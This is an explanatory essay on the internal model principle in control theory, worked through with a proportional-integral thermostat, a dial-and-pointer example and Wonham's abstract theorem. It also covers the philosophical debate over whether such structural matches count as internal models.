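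The last two columns of the table are evidence against the most obvious candidate, the weather. The integral term settles at 3,000 watts both on the colder day and on the milder day with the window open. It would also settle there at −5 °C with the hallway door ajar and k at 120. If the sun brought in 1,000 watts on the −10 °C day, the term would fall to 2,000 watts, the same as on an overcast day at 0 °C. Since the integral is the controller's whole state, nothing else in the thermostat distinguishes these cases.

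Before the room reaches its new steady state, its temperature dips by 1.09 degrees when the weather turns colder and by 1.04 when the window opens. The dips differ because a leakier room also responds a little differently to the heater. Someone who had a precise chart recorder and knew the house well might tell the two events apart. But the integrator stores only the summed error over each episode, which is 20,000 degree-seconds both times.

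Heat load is a much better candidate, though it is not quite right either. If the heater ages and delivers only 80% of the power that the thermostat commands, the load at 0 °C outside is still 2,000 watts, but the integral term settles at 2,500. The integral term matches the command that keeps the error at zero under present conditions, which is the required input that the nonlinear theory starts from. That input equals the heat load when the heater delivers all the power commanded.

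The thermostat also measures the error only at its thermometer. A footnote in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a house whose owner had new ovens installed against the other side of the thermostat's wall. When dinner was baking on a cold day, the ovens warmed the thermostat's corner and the owner froze in the study. An integrator in that thermostat would have lowered its running total while most of the house still needed as much heat as before.

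The match fails altogether when the heater reaches its limit. If someone opens the window wide and k rises to 300, the load at 0 °C outside is 6,000 watts, more than the heater can supply. The room settles at 16.7 °C with the heater at full power. The error of 3.3 degrees then adds 600 watts to the integral term every hour, although the load is no longer changing. After the window closes, the thermostat keeps the heat too high until the room has been too warm for long enough to bring the integral term down. Control engineers call this reset windup, and *PID Control* covers several ways to prevent it.

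So one can learn about the weather from the integrator's state only if one already knows the leakage, the setpoint, the condition of the heater and the other sources of heat. If those stay fixed, one can infer the outdoor temperature from the integral term, just as one could from the gas bill. The thermostat uses the integral term only to set the heater, which must supply the same extra 1,000 watts whether the cause is a cold front or a window.

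### When the load keeps changing

All of this assumed that conditions hold still for long enough for the room to settle. Let the outdoor temperature instead fall steadily by 1 degree an hour. The heat load then grows by 100 watts an hour, or 0.028 watts a second, and the integral term has to grow at the same rate. It grows only while the room is too cold, at 0.05 watts per second for each degree of error. The room therefore settles into a constant error:

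e = 0.028/0.05 ≈ 0.56 degrees

This error lasts as long as the cooling does. A larger K_i would shrink it but would also make the loop more prone to oscillate, and only a second integrator would remove it.

Many industrial controllers have a third term, proportional to the rate at which the error is changing. *PID Control* describes this derivative term as a form of prediction, because it extends the current trend of the error in a straight line a short way into the future. On a steadily cooling day, the derivative term contributes nothing once the error has settled at 0.56 degrees, because the error is no longer changing even though the outdoor temperature is still falling.

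A daily cycle is harder still. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings by 5 degrees either side of 0 °C every 24 hours, so that the heat load swings between 1,500 and 2,500 watts. The frequency ω is 0.0000727 radians per second, and the amplitude of the error is

500ω / |K_i − C_hω² + i(k + K)ω| ≈ 0.84 degrees

With constant heating and no thermostat, the room's heat capacity would limit the daily swing to 1.33 degrees either side of the average. The proportional thermostat alone would cut it to 0.81. Adding the integrator removes the average error of 4 degrees but, with these gains, makes the swing slightly larger.

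During such a cycle, the integral term does not even match the current heat load. It swings by 577 watts while the load swings by 500, and it lags the load by nearly four hours. If the outside air is coldest at 4 a.m., the term keeps rising until shortly before 8, so someone using it to judge current conditions between those times would wrongly conclude that the air was still getting colder.

Adding the missing generator, here an oscillator with a 24-hour period driven by the error, would remedy this. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) gives a design for periodic signals of known frequency in which the controller feeds back the states of both the generator and the plant. If the loop stays stable, the 0.84-degree swing fades over the following days. In the simplified room, adding a term K_o s/(s² + ω²) to the controller keeps the loop stable for any positive K_o, though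 the delay in a real radiator would limit K_o. The two numbers in the oscillator would settle at the size and timing of the daily variation in heating. They could not be used to identify the cause any more specifically than the integrator could, since a family that cooks at six every evening also produces a 24-hour component.

Unlike the integrator, the oscillator has to be set to the right period. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main difference between integral control and its generalizations. The equation "no change" generates every constant signal and has no parameter to adjust, but a generator of any richer signal has parameters that must match the real signal for regulation to be exact. The paper calls integral control the clearest success of regulation theory and regards calibration as the obstacle to repeating that success,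 because in a variable environment there may be no true parameter value to match. A 24-hour period is unusually easy to match because the Earth's rotation sets it.

If the integrator has a model, it is that the load stays constant. The load does change on most days, but the thermostat works because the load is nearly constant over an hour or two and feedback corrects the integrator's estimate whenever it drifts. Only the assumption of constancy is built in, while the estimate of the load's size comes from the error.

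### Thermostats on the market

Only some types of thermostat contain even this much. European energy-labelling rules sort heating controls into eight classes. The European Commission's *Packages of Space Heaters* lists them with the percentage each adds to a heater's rated seasonal efficiency. The theorem does not cover Class I, the on-off room thermostat common in homes, which adds 1%.

Controls in some of the other classes measure the outside temperature. BEAMA's *Temperature control classes from EU Regulation 811/2013* defines a class II control as one that sets the temperature of the water leaving the heater from the outside temperature and a chosen compensation curve. This is feedforward control, and the definition includes no room sensor, so the control would respond to the drop to −10 °C but not to the open window.

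Class IV contains the "TPI" (time-proportional-integral) thermostats, which vary the fraction of each cycle that an on-off heater runs. *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* (Haidekker, 2014) explains how to build one that works in 30-minute cycles. At the start of each cycle, the thermostat turns the furnace on for a base fraction of the cycle, plus 20 to 25% of the cycle for every degree the room is too cold. At the end of the cycle, it adds a small multiple of the remaining error to the base fraction, which therefore acts as an integrator. In the living room, with the 5,000-watt heater and 0 °C outside, the base fraction would settle at 0.40, or 12 minutes in every 30.

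The heater has a 40% duty cycle under both this thermostat and the plain switch. Haidekker's design stores this figure in memory, and erasing it would leave the room cold for several cycles. The temperature still rises and falls by about 0.4 degrees as the furnace turns on and off, so only the error the thermostat samples once per cycle goes to zero.

Commercial devices mix the designs. *HVAC Control System Having Integrated CPH Cycling Control and Deadband Staging* (Zhou, Feinberg and Henk, 2012), a patent for the heating manufacturer Trane, describes a thermostat that computes its duty cycle with a proportional-integral loop while the room is within half a degree of the setpoint. Further away, the thermostat switches to a simple on-off rule, but the loop's integrator keeps running in the background so that the change back is smooth.

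A thermostat's class label does not always settle the matter either. The definition of class IV requires an on-off ratio "proportional to room temperature" but, despite the class's name, does not mention an integral, so a device could apparently qualify without one. According to Nest's *Energy Related Product (ErP) Directive* sheet, the Nest Learning Thermostat belongs to class IV when it controls an on-off heating system and to class VI, which combines weather compensation with a room sensor, when it connects to a boiler through the OpenTherm interface. The answer for this thermostat may therefore depend on the boiler.

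## The general version: a controller whose states mirror the outside world

The linear theorem does not apply to regulators that contain a switch, a lookup table or a digital counter. In *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, Wonham (1976) proved a version that can apply to them. He showed that, for abstract automata, which step from one state to the next by a fixed rule, a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of the exosystem. In 2018 Wonham restated the result using only "plain sets and functions". Time advances in steps, the states don't have to be numbers, and nothing has to be linear or continuous.

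The conclusion also differs from that of the linear theorem, in which the controller contains a part with the right dynamics. In the general theorem, each exosystem state is paired with its own controller state, and the two systems step through these pairs together. This is a structural match, but whether it is also a generator copy depends on what the controller does when it receives no input.

### Two pointers on a dial

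Picture a dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. One pointer is the exosystem. It moves forward one place at every tick and goes from 3 back to 0, so its position follows the rule e → e + 1, modulo 4. (In this example e is the exosystem's state, not the error.)

The controller moves a second pointer, at position c, and has to keep it level with the first. The plant merely displays the controller's position, so the error is e − c, again modulo 4. At every tick the controller adds the error and one more:

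c → c + 1 + (e − c)

The table starts with the pointers two places apart. Its last two columns follow another controller, which leaves out the "+1".

| Tick | Exosystem | Controller with +1 | Error | Controller without +1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

With the +1, the error disappears after one step from any starting position, because c + 1 + (e − c) equals e + 1, the exosystem's next position. From then on the rule reduces to c → c + 1, and the controller counts round the dial by itself, in step with the exosystem. Without the +1, the controller moves to e just as the exosystem moves to e + 1, so the error stays at 1.

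The controller without the +1 is an integrator in discrete time. It would track a stationary exosystem perfectly, but it lags behind a moving one by a constant amount, as the proportional-integral thermostat does on a steadily cooling day. The +1 removes this lag only if the exosystem moves one place per tick. If it moved two, the controller with the +1 would also trail by one place forever.

### The four assumptions

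Let x be the state of the whole system, which consists of the states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller. The rule f takes x to the next whole state, the rule g takes the exosystem's state e to its next state, and c(x) is the controller's part of x. In the dial example, x is a pair (e, c), so there are sixteen whole states.

Wonham calls the first assumption internal stability. From any starting point, the whole system must end up in a state that the exosystem's state fixes completely. If σ(e) is the settled state that goes with e, the assumption has two parts:

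f(σ(e)) = σ(g(e)) for every e

for every x there is an N such that fⁿ(x) is a settled state whenever n ≥ N

Here fⁿ means f applied n times. For the dial, σ(e) = (e, e) and N = 1 is enough. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". He assumes a finite number of states and omits the technical details of the infinite case. The proportional-integral thermostat belongs to the infinite case, because its error shrinks towards zero but generally doesn't reach it in finite time.

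The second assumption is perfect regulation. Let G be the set of whole states that count as on target, which normally means the states with zero error. Every settled state must be one of them:

σ(e) ∈ G for every e

The third assumption, error feedback, makes the controller autonomous while the system is on target. If two on-target states contain the same controller state, the controller must also be in the same state one step later:

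if x and y are in G and c(x) = c(y), then c(f(x)) = c(f(y))

In the dial example, a controller at 2 always moves to 3 when the error is zero. When the error is not zero, its next state can vary. From 2, it moves to 1 if the exosystem is at 0 and stays at 2 if the exosystem is at 1.

The fourth assumption is exosystem detectability. Two different settled states must sooner or later show up as different controller states:

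if x and y are different settled states, then c(fⁿ(x)) ≠ c(fⁿ(y)) for some n ≥ 0

Someone who knew all the rules and watched only the controller could then work out the exosystem's starting state. In the dial example, a single observation of the controller is enough.

### Why the states pair up

The proof is short. It begins by constructing the controller's own rule. Given a controller state, choose any on-target whole state that contains it, advance the whole system by one step, and read off the new controller state. Because of error feedback every choice gives the same answer, so there is a single rule h with

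c(f(x)) = h(c(x)) for every x in G

Now pair each exosystem state with the controller state that accompanies it once the system has settled, φ(e) = c(σ(e)). Since regulation is perfect, σ(e) lies in G and the rule h applies to it. Together with internal stability, this gives

h(φ(e)) = c(f(σ(e))) = c(σ(g(e))) = φ(g(e))

So advancing the exosystem and then applying the map φ gives the same controller state as applying φ first and then advancing the controller. In this sense, φ is compatible with both dynamics.

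It remains to show that φ never pairs two exosystem states with the same controller state. If it did, the controller would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases, because h depends only on the controller's state. Detectability rules that out, so φ is one-to-one.

An example from the online explainer *distilling the internal model principle* shows what error feedback and detectability each contribute. It starts with a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, such as 0.1011…, and at each step doubles it and drops the whole part, which shifts every digit one place to the left. A sensor that shows only the first digit after the point eventually reveals the entire number, one digit at a time. Detectability allows this, but error feedback doesn't, because the current digit doesn't determine the next one. When both conditions hold, the current controller state determines all later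 ones, so any difference that will ever appear must be there from the start.

The controller therefore needs at least as many states as the exosystem. A controller for the dial needs at least four. The on-off thermostat has a single bit, so it could mirror an exosystem with at most two states.

### States that the controller lumps together

Suppose the second pointer has only two positions, "even" and "odd", and must match the first pointer's parity. Once it matches, it can alternate by itself and the parity error stays at zero. The map φ still respects both dynamics. But the controller goes through the same sequence whether the exosystem started at 0 or at 2, so detectability fails and φ is not one-to-one. *Distilling the internal model principle* gives a more extreme example, in which a robot walks to the right forever along the whole numbers. An even-odd controller reproduces the alternation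 in parity but not the robot's movement to the right.

The same explainer compares this kind of lumping to a voltmeter that displays two decimal places. It shows 1.23 for every voltage between 1.225 and 1.235, so nobody can tell from one reading which of those voltages it measured.

According to Wonham, one could drop the detectability requirement by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which merges states that the controller never distinguishes from each other. In the parity example, that leaves two states, even and odd, and the map is one-to-one again.

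In the living room example, this replacement removes nearly every distinction between outside conditions. A cold sunny day and a milder overcast one that need the same heating count as one state of the observable factor, because the integrator doesn't distinguish them. The copy of the exosystem guaranteed by the general theorem is faithful only to distinctions that already make a difference inside the controller. If the plant stays on target whatever the controller does, and the controller never changes, the observable factor and the "model" each have only one state.

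### Deriving autonomy from robustness

Assuming error feedback is awkward when asking whether good regulators need models, because a good regulator might work in some other way. In a second theorem, Wonham derives error feedback instead of assuming it. The theorem allows the parameters of the exosystem, the plant and the controller to vary, and requires internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability to hold for every combination of values.

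The key premise, which Wonham calls rich parameter perturbation, is that if we fix a state of the exosystem and vary the parameters of the exosystem and the plant, the states in which these two settle range over all their possible states. The controller's next state stays the same throughout, because the controller's settled behaviour depends only on its own parameters. So its next state doesn't depend on the exosystem or the plant, but only on its present state, which is the definition of autonomy.

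In the living room, for example, a cold front and an open window can require the same heater power, and a controller on target must hold that power steady in both cases. If it changed its output according to the outdoor temperature, that output would be wrong in at least one case.

Few plants vary as richly as the premise requires. For example, it excludes a house whose walls and openings never change, where feedforward from an outdoor sensor would be enough.

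As in the linear theorem, the exosystem's rule stays fixed. A change of parameter only moves its state, as if somebody had pushed the first pointer forward one place. Wonham illustrates this with Mark Twain, who as an apprentice river pilot learned to steer by the shape of the river in his head. The banks shift, and Wonham suggests that the "shape" can be any typical trajectory. If the pointer began to move two places at a time, the rule itself would have changed, which would correspond to a different river in Wonham's example.

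### A model of what?

Baltieri and colleagues examine which of the theorem's assumptions yield which conclusion, and they divide the assumptions differently from Wonham. The first assumption specifies only which parts affect which. The environment (their term for the exosystem) runs by itself, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller observes the plant. The second is that the whole system eventually enters the target set and never leaves. The third is that the controller is autonomous once the system has settled.

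These three assumptions are enough to prove that the controller models the whole settled system, including the controller itself. Here, one system models another if there is a map from the states of the second onto the states of the first that respects both dynamics. Several states of the original system may map to the same state of the model, so the proof does not require detectability. It uses a simple map, which takes a state of the whole system and keeps only the controller's part.

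Baltieri and colleagues need a fourth assumption to get a model of the environment alone, namely that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one settled state of the whole system. They call this assumption "quite strong, and hard to motivate in practice". Wonham builds the same requirement into internal stability, where σ(e) is a single state for each e.

A heater on a timer shows what this requirement excludes. Suppose it is always 0 °C outside, and a 5,000-watt heater runs for 12 minutes in every 30 regardless of the room's temperature. On average it supplies the 2,000 watts that the room needs, and eventually the temperature stays within half a degree of 20 °C. If that band is the target, the first three assumptions hold. The timer then counts as a model of the whole system, and its position indicates whether the room is warming or cooling. But it can't be a model of the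 environment, because a map assigns only one timer state to each environment state, and the environment has a single state while the timer has many.

The on-off thermostat fails the fourth assumption in the same way. With a constant 0 °C outside, the room and the switch keep cycling, so one state of the weather corresponds to many states of the loop. The assumption is much easier to defend for linear systems, because in a stable linear loop the effects of the starting state die away and what remains depends only on the exosystem. This is not guaranteed in a loop with a timer, a switch or several resting points.

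Baltieri and colleagues regard the theorem with three assumptions as the stronger result because it requires less. But it provides weaker evidence about the outside world, because any regulator that runs by itself once the system has settled will qualify, whatever sets its rhythm. They also point out that the map exists in the designer's description of the two systems, not as a mechanism inside the controller.

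On the dial, c + 1 + (e − c) equals e + 1, so a device that read the exosystem's position directly and moved to the next place would follow the same rule f as the error-driven controller. The theorem therefore assigns both devices the same model. But they behave differently if the input wire is cut when the pointers agree at position 2, so that the input reads zero from then on. The error-driven controller goes on to 3, 0 and 1, while the direct reader moves to 1 and stays there.

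According to Baltieri and colleagues, the autonomy assumption corresponds to what cognitive scientists call "decouplability" or "detachability". The example suggests that Wonham's formal condition is weaker than these words imply. It requires only that one could calculate the controller's next state from its present one while the system is on target, not that the controller would carry on without its input. The direct reader meets this condition because the two pointers happen to agree. In the linear theorem, the equation with zero input does show that the controller would carry on, because the designer specifies that it receives only the error. Whether a controller contains a copy of the generator therefore depends on its wiring as well as on a map between states.

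### Noise and tolerance bands

Many working controllers are not autonomous on target even in the formal sense. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a controller that faces noise and has some margin for error around its setpoint. It must react to the noise to keep the system within the margin.

The on-off thermostat violates the condition even without noise. The thermometer reading flips its switch while the temperature is well inside the target range of 19 to 21 °C, so the stored bit alone doesn't determine the next bit.

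Suppose the first pointer on the dial occasionally misses a tick, and the target allows an error of one place. The error-driven controller always moves to e + 1, so it is never more than one place off. But its next move now depends on the exosystem even when the controller is on target. From position 2, it goes to 3 if the exosystem is also at 2, and stays at 2 if the exosystem is at 1. An autonomous controller that kept counting would gain a place at every missed tick and leave the target at the second. If the pointer misses ticks at random, no deterministic counter can stay in step with it.

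Treating small errors as zero, and an almost autonomous controller as autonomous, may work for a proportional-integral thermostat close to its setpoint, where the remaining error is small and fading. It doesn't work in general, because tolerable errors can add up to an intolerable one, as when the dial misses two ticks. An approximate version of the theorem would need a bound on how such errors accumulate, and Wonham does not give one.

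Virgo and colleagues note that the theorem of Baltieri and colleagues also requires the controller to observe the plant fully, which limits its use for embodied agents. A thermometer is enough in the one-equation room, whose only state is its temperature, but not in a real room, where the walls also store heat and the thermostat has no sensor in them.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

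A sceptic could say that the theorem is almost trivial, because it assumes that the controller runs by itself and that its states reveal the exosystem's, and concludes that the controller runs through a copy of the exosystem's states. *Distilling the internal model principle* makes the connection exact for a simplified setting in which every state counts as on target. It shows that error feedback and detectability together are equivalent to a one-to-one correspondence between the states of the observed system and those of the controller. The dynamics can then be carried from one to the other by relabelling the states.

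The proof uses regulation only to ensure that the settled states lie in the region where the controller is autonomous. If the controller were autonomous everywhere, the argument would hold without any reference to errors or targets, and it would apply to a clock that regulates nothing.

The reply is that the conclusion does follow quickly from the premises, but the interesting claim is that the premises describe real controllers that do their job, and that Wonham didn't choose them merely to get the result.

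This reply is a good one for exact regulation by error feedback, where the controller's autonomy follows from how an engineer wired it. If the exosystem keeps moving, the controller can stay on target only by producing the right motion itself, as the counter does and the integrator doesn't. In that case the theorem is useful to the designer, because it implies that tuning cannot fix a controller whose state stays constant when the error is zero.

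The reply is much less convincing for a controller that keeps taking in fresh observations while it succeeds. Such a controller may hold its target very well without satisfying either error feedback or the rich perturbation premise that would imply error feedback, so one would need a separate argument that it contains a model. Wonham describes the principle in this form as representing only a primitive "intelligence", and leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

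Even if every premise holds, a map that respects both dynamics may not deserve the name "model". Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition is far too permissive.

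## Is a matching structure enough to count as a model?

Thobani challenges the general theorem's definition of an internal model, not its proof. The definition requires that the controller's next state depend only on its present state, and that each state of the exosystem correspond to a different state of the controller. If objects that plainly contain no model also meet these conditions, proving that good regulators meet them doesn't establish that good regulators contain models.

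Philosophers call this a triviality argument. Thobani lists three responses: replace the definition, drop the concept, or accept that internal models are far more common than anyone supposed. Thobani favours a new definition, and points out that people who cite these theorems often already have a richer one in mind. For example, Seligman and three co-authors cited the good regulator theorem in 2013 as proof that brains need internal models, by which they meant representations that can form expectations and simulate possible futures.

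The good regulator theorem requires much less, only that the regulator's state be some function of the state of the system it regulates. Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees then counts as a model of the hole's location, because a constant is a function of anything. The general internal model principle requires different controller states for different exosystem states. This excludes the putter, so Thobani needs other examples against the principle.

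### A spring that follows the ground

One example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumpy terrain. The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel, and its state is the height H and the change in height ΔH before the next step. The frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. The system counts as on target when the bicycle is level.

Thobani chooses ground that gradually flattens. The change in height, ΔH, halves at each step until it drops below 0.1, and is zero after that. From a height of 0 and a first change of 0.8, the heights run 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.55, and then stay constant. Thobani also stipulates that the spring has a different length for every height. Each state of the spring then matches exactly one state of the ground, and because the ground follows a fixed rule, so does the spring. Once the ground is flat, the force on the spring stops changing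 and the spring keeps its length. The example satisfies both the theorem's assumptions and its definition of a model.

But the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing it. If the rider lifts the wheel, the match ends at once, and nobody can use the spring alone to predict the shape of the ground ahead.

The physics of this example is doubtful. On level ground, a real spring carries the same weight at the top of a hill as at the bottom, so it has the same length in both places. A column of mercury would make the point better, because its length is different at every temperature. The bicycle also ends up level whatever the spring does, because the ground flattens out. So the example shows only that the definition lets in a device that has no model, which is all Thobani needs. It doesn't show that such a device can regulate successfully.

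An obvious reply is to require that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller while the system is on target. This excludes the spring, because the ground keeps acting on it. In the four-position dial example, it would also exclude the device that reads the exosystem's pointer directly, but the error-driven counter would still qualify.

Thobani answers that people who apply the principle to brains would then have to check whether brains are cut off in this way, which they haven't done. The more serious answer is a second counterexample, which the stricter requirement doesn't exclude.

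### A rock that keeps time with the waves

A rock lies by the sea, where high and low waves alternate at regular intervals. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. In either case the rock stays there, and the sea has no further effect on it. The rock also contains a clock, because its declining radioactivity puts it in a different internal state at every tick.

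The table gives the wave that arrives at each tick.

| Tick | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | low |
| 1 | low | high |
| 2 | high | low |
| 3 | low | high |

We can sort the rock's states into two groups. Group A contains "on the beach at an even tick" and "on the seabed at an odd tick", and group B contains everything else. The wave is high whenever the rock is in group A and low whenever it is in group B. The rock moves from A to B and back in step with the sea, although the sea has no influence on the rock. The rock therefore contains a model of the waves by the definition, even in its stricter form.

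The same recipe works for any exosystem with a fixed rule g. The rock's clock gives the time t, and its resting place gives the exosystem's starting state e₀. Together they determine the present state:

e(t) = gᵗ(e₀)

If we group all pairs (t, e₀) that give the same e(t), the groups will mirror the exosystem. A rock with four possible resting places could mirror the pointer on the dial. Thobani adapts this trick from an older debate about whether a rock implements every possible computation.

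The rock's states match the sea's only when they are grouped. Ungrouped, the rock passes through endlessly many states while the sea has only two, so it fails for the same reason as the heater on a timer, which also had many states for one state of the outside world. One could therefore require that someone be able to identify the groups without looking at the waves. Thobani argues that this is generally impossible. Each group has infinitely many members, so nobody could list them all, and there is no reason to expect the members to have anything in common apart from belonging to the group.

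The rock and the alternating waves do have something in common, though. Anyone with a Geiger counter could convert the radiation level into a tick number, check whether it is even, note where the rock lies, and forecast the next wave without seeing the sea. So the requirement works better against rocks paired with complicated exosystems than against the rock in the example. It does show that the information about the waves is in the rule for reading the rock, because the forecaster has to know that the waves alternate and build this into the rule. A wristwatch and a note of the first wave would work just as well as the rock.

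### Moving the hands of a clock

Harwood's explainer gives the simpler example of two accurate clocks in different towns. Their states match one to one, each clock runs by itself, and nobody needs an odd grouping of states to read the time from either. By every requirement so far, each clock contains a model of the other. Yet moving the hands of one clock, or breaking it, has no effect on the other.

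Harwood expects a world model to change when the world does, and the clocks are only correlated. A stricter definition could require the match to survive interventions on the exosystem, which would rule out the clocks. It would also rule out the rock, because if a storm sent two high waves in a row, the rock would be out of step from then on. It wouldn't rule out the spring, which changes its length as soon as somebody raises the ground.

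Error feedback lets a controller be cut off from the outside world at some times and respond to changes in it at others. The error-driven counter on the dial runs by itself while the pointers match, and catches up if somebody pushes the exosystem's pointer forward. The integrator in a thermostat behaves similarly, but it responds more slowly, and only to outside changes that affect the room's temperature.

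A controller that is cut off when on target and corrects itself when off target differs from all three counterexamples, but that may not be enough for a model. The earlier clock in an empty house would also meet these conditions if it corrected itself by a radio time signal every night, even though nothing in the house depends on the clock.

### What it takes for a state to be used

Thobani argues that a matching structure must also have a use to count as a model. Its variables must be ones that an agent, which may be a controller or a person, can use as predictions about variables in the target system, and the fit between them must help to explain the agent's success at some task. Whether something is a model therefore depends partly on who or what is using it. Thobani expects enactivists, who explain cognition by an organism's activity without internal representations, to disagree, and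 replies that they will need some other way to keep their notion of a model from becoming trivial.

The table shows which counterexamples each requirement removes.

| Requirement | Spring | Rock | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exosystem has no effect on it while on target | removed | stays | stays |
| One can identify its states without consulting the exosystem | stays | removed, unless the pattern is simple | stays |
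| The match survives changes to the exosystem | stays | removed | removed |
| The system uses the state as a prediction | removed | removed | removed |

The spring's entry in the last row depends on the words "as a prediction". On a real trail, a jammed spring would give a rougher ride, so the spring's movement does contribute to the bicycle's performance. Thobani objects that the spring doesn't use the match to predict the ground or to work out what state to be in. "Used" can therefore mean that a state contributes to success, or that it contributes by serving as a prediction, and a thermostat might meet only one of these conditions.

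*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) describes a way to test whether a system uses the match between its own structure and that of its environment. Its example is a rat that has learned a maze. Certain cells in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, tend to fire together in a pattern that matches the maze's layout. If the rat uses this match, distorting the pattern should make the rat worse at finding food, and larger distortions should make it worse still.

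A sceptic could say that such an experiment shows only that the pattern affects the rat's behaviour, and that its match with the maze is irrelevant. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that changing the pattern always changes what the rat does, but whether the rat still finds the food depends on whether the pattern matches the maze. If the experimenter altered the maze to fit the distorted pattern, the rat would succeed again.

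We can run both halves of this experiment on the proportional-integral thermostat. It is 0 °C outside, the room is at 20 °C, and the integral term is at 2,000 watts. If somebody sets the term to 3,000 watts by hand, the room warms by 1.1 degrees before the thermostat brings it back. If the outdoor temperature also drops to −10 °C at that moment, the room stays at exactly 20 °C. The thermostat's success depends on the stored number matching the heat load, and in this sense the thermostat uses the match.

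However, many simple devices use a match of this sort. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, considers a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound reaches it. The cell's two states correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, and this correspondence lets the cricket escape from bats. On a loose definition, the cell therefore represents structure in the world. Artiga contrasts this with a stricter definition, which requires the system to use the relations between its states. Someone travelling from Paris to Berlin with a map uses the distances between the dots as well as which dot stands for which city. The cricket doesn't use the relation between "on" and "off" in this way.

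The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat resembles the cricket's cell. It bends as the room warms, so similar temperatures give it similar shapes. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that the thermostat doesn't need similar shapes for similar temperatures. One could scramble the shapes, so that the shape for 33 °C looked more like the one for 17 °C than the one for 34 °C. The thermostat would still work as long as each shape occurred at its own temperature and set the furnace correctly.

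The integrator depends on more structure than the strip does. To get from 2,000 to 3,000 watts, it has to pass through the values in between, and a longer cold spell has to raise it further. The order of its states matters, because if somebody rewired it so that a higher total sometimes meant less heat, the thermostat would respond to some cold spells by turning the heater down. The integrator still has much less structure than a map, since everything it stores lies along a single line.

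### Running without the object

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, uses maps as the standard for what a representation does and lists four features: a map resembles the terrain in structure, guides action, works when the terrain is absent (a person in Europe can study a map of Tokyo), and lets its user discover that it is wrong. He requires all four because things that aren't representations can have some of them. A key works because its structure matches that of its lock, but nobody thinks that the key represents the lock.

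Detachment from the terrain comes in degrees. A driver using satellite navigation can check each instruction against the view, but the device also announces turns that are not yet in sight. The map of Tokyo can be used with no contact with the city at all. A controller with error feedback is never completely detached, because any error produces a signal that brings in outside information. But Thobani also allows for degrees of detachment, and thinks that requiring an internal model to be completely detached is too strict.

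Control theory has devices that can run detached from the body. In *The emulation theory of representation*, Grush (2004) calls a forward model an "emulator". This is the kind of plant simulation discussed with the pendulum experiment. While the body moves, the emulator runs alongside it and supplies expected feedback. When the body is at rest, the controller can run the emulator alone to predict an action's results.

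Grush builds this on the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a system's state from noisy measurements. At each step, the filter predicts the new state from its old estimate and the latest command:

predicted state = V × (old estimate) + command

V is a table of weights that describes how the system changes by itself. The filter compares the predicted measurement with the actual one and corrects its estimate by some fraction of the difference. If the fraction is one, the controller receives the sensor readings as feedback, as in an ordinary feedback loop. If the fraction is zero, only V and the commands determine how the estimate changes. Setting the fraction to zero therefore shows what a device can do without correction from its sensors.

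### A thermostat with a frozen sensor

We can do the same to the living-room thermostats by freezing the error signal at zero. The proportional thermostat turns the heater off, and if it is 0 °C outside, the room cools to 0 °C. The on-off thermostat leaves the heater as it was, so the room drifts towards 0 °C if the heater was off or 50 °C if it was on. If the signal is frozen while the proportional-integral thermostat is holding the room at 20 °C, the thermostat keeps supplying 2,000 watts, and the room stays at 20 °C without a working thermometer as long as conditions stay the same.

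Suppose the outdoor temperature then drops to −10 °C. The heater still supplies 2,000 watts, which is enough to keep the room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, so the room cools to 10 °C over the next couple of days. One could say either that the thermostat wrongly predicted a constant heat load or that its output was stuck.

One reason to call the thermostat's held power a prediction is that the integrator preserves information about earlier conditions, which the thermostat then applies to later ones. If the sensor had failed during a steady spell at −10 °C, for example, the heater would have held at 3,000 watts.

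An integrator with a frozen input holds its last output, but a valve that rusts in place also keeps its last setting, and nobody says the valve predicts the weather. The blog post *The middle distance* (2019) describes an imaginary "super-sunflower" that follows the sun and, when the sun disappears, keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute. After an hour of cloud it has turned 15 degrees and still faces roughly the right way, while an ordinary sunflower that stopped moving would be 15 degrees off. The integrator is like the ordinary sunflower, and its heater power stays right only because the load doesn't change. Only when the signal is constant does producing it look the same as having stopped.

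A thermostat with a full emulator of the room could also let the room fall to 10 °C, so the fall doesn't settle the question. Suppose this thermostat lost its sensors when it was 0 °C outside and kept assuming that temperature as the weather got colder. It would keep supplying 2,000 watts, and its simulated room would stay at 20 °C while the real one sank to 10 °C. We would call this a false prediction, because the emulator contains a value for the room's temperature that we can compare with the real one.

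Only the thermostat with the emulator can evaluate a heater power before using it. Given a proposed 3,000 watts, the emulator would calculate that the room would head for 30 °C, and the thermostat could reject that power without changing the heater's output. The integrator has no input for a proposed heater power and no value for the room's temperature, so it can supply only the power to use now.

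The integrator also changes its estimate when the estimate is already right. If someone opens a window for a few minutes, cools the room by half a degree and shuts it again, the heat load at 20 °C returns to 2,000 watts and the integral term is still almost exactly right. But because the room is too cold, the term climbs to about 2,140 watts over roughly three hours before it comes back down. A Kalman filter with information about the open window would predict the low reading and leave its estimate of the load unchanged. The thermostat's error signal measures only how far the room is from 20 °C, which can change for reasons other than a wrong estimate.

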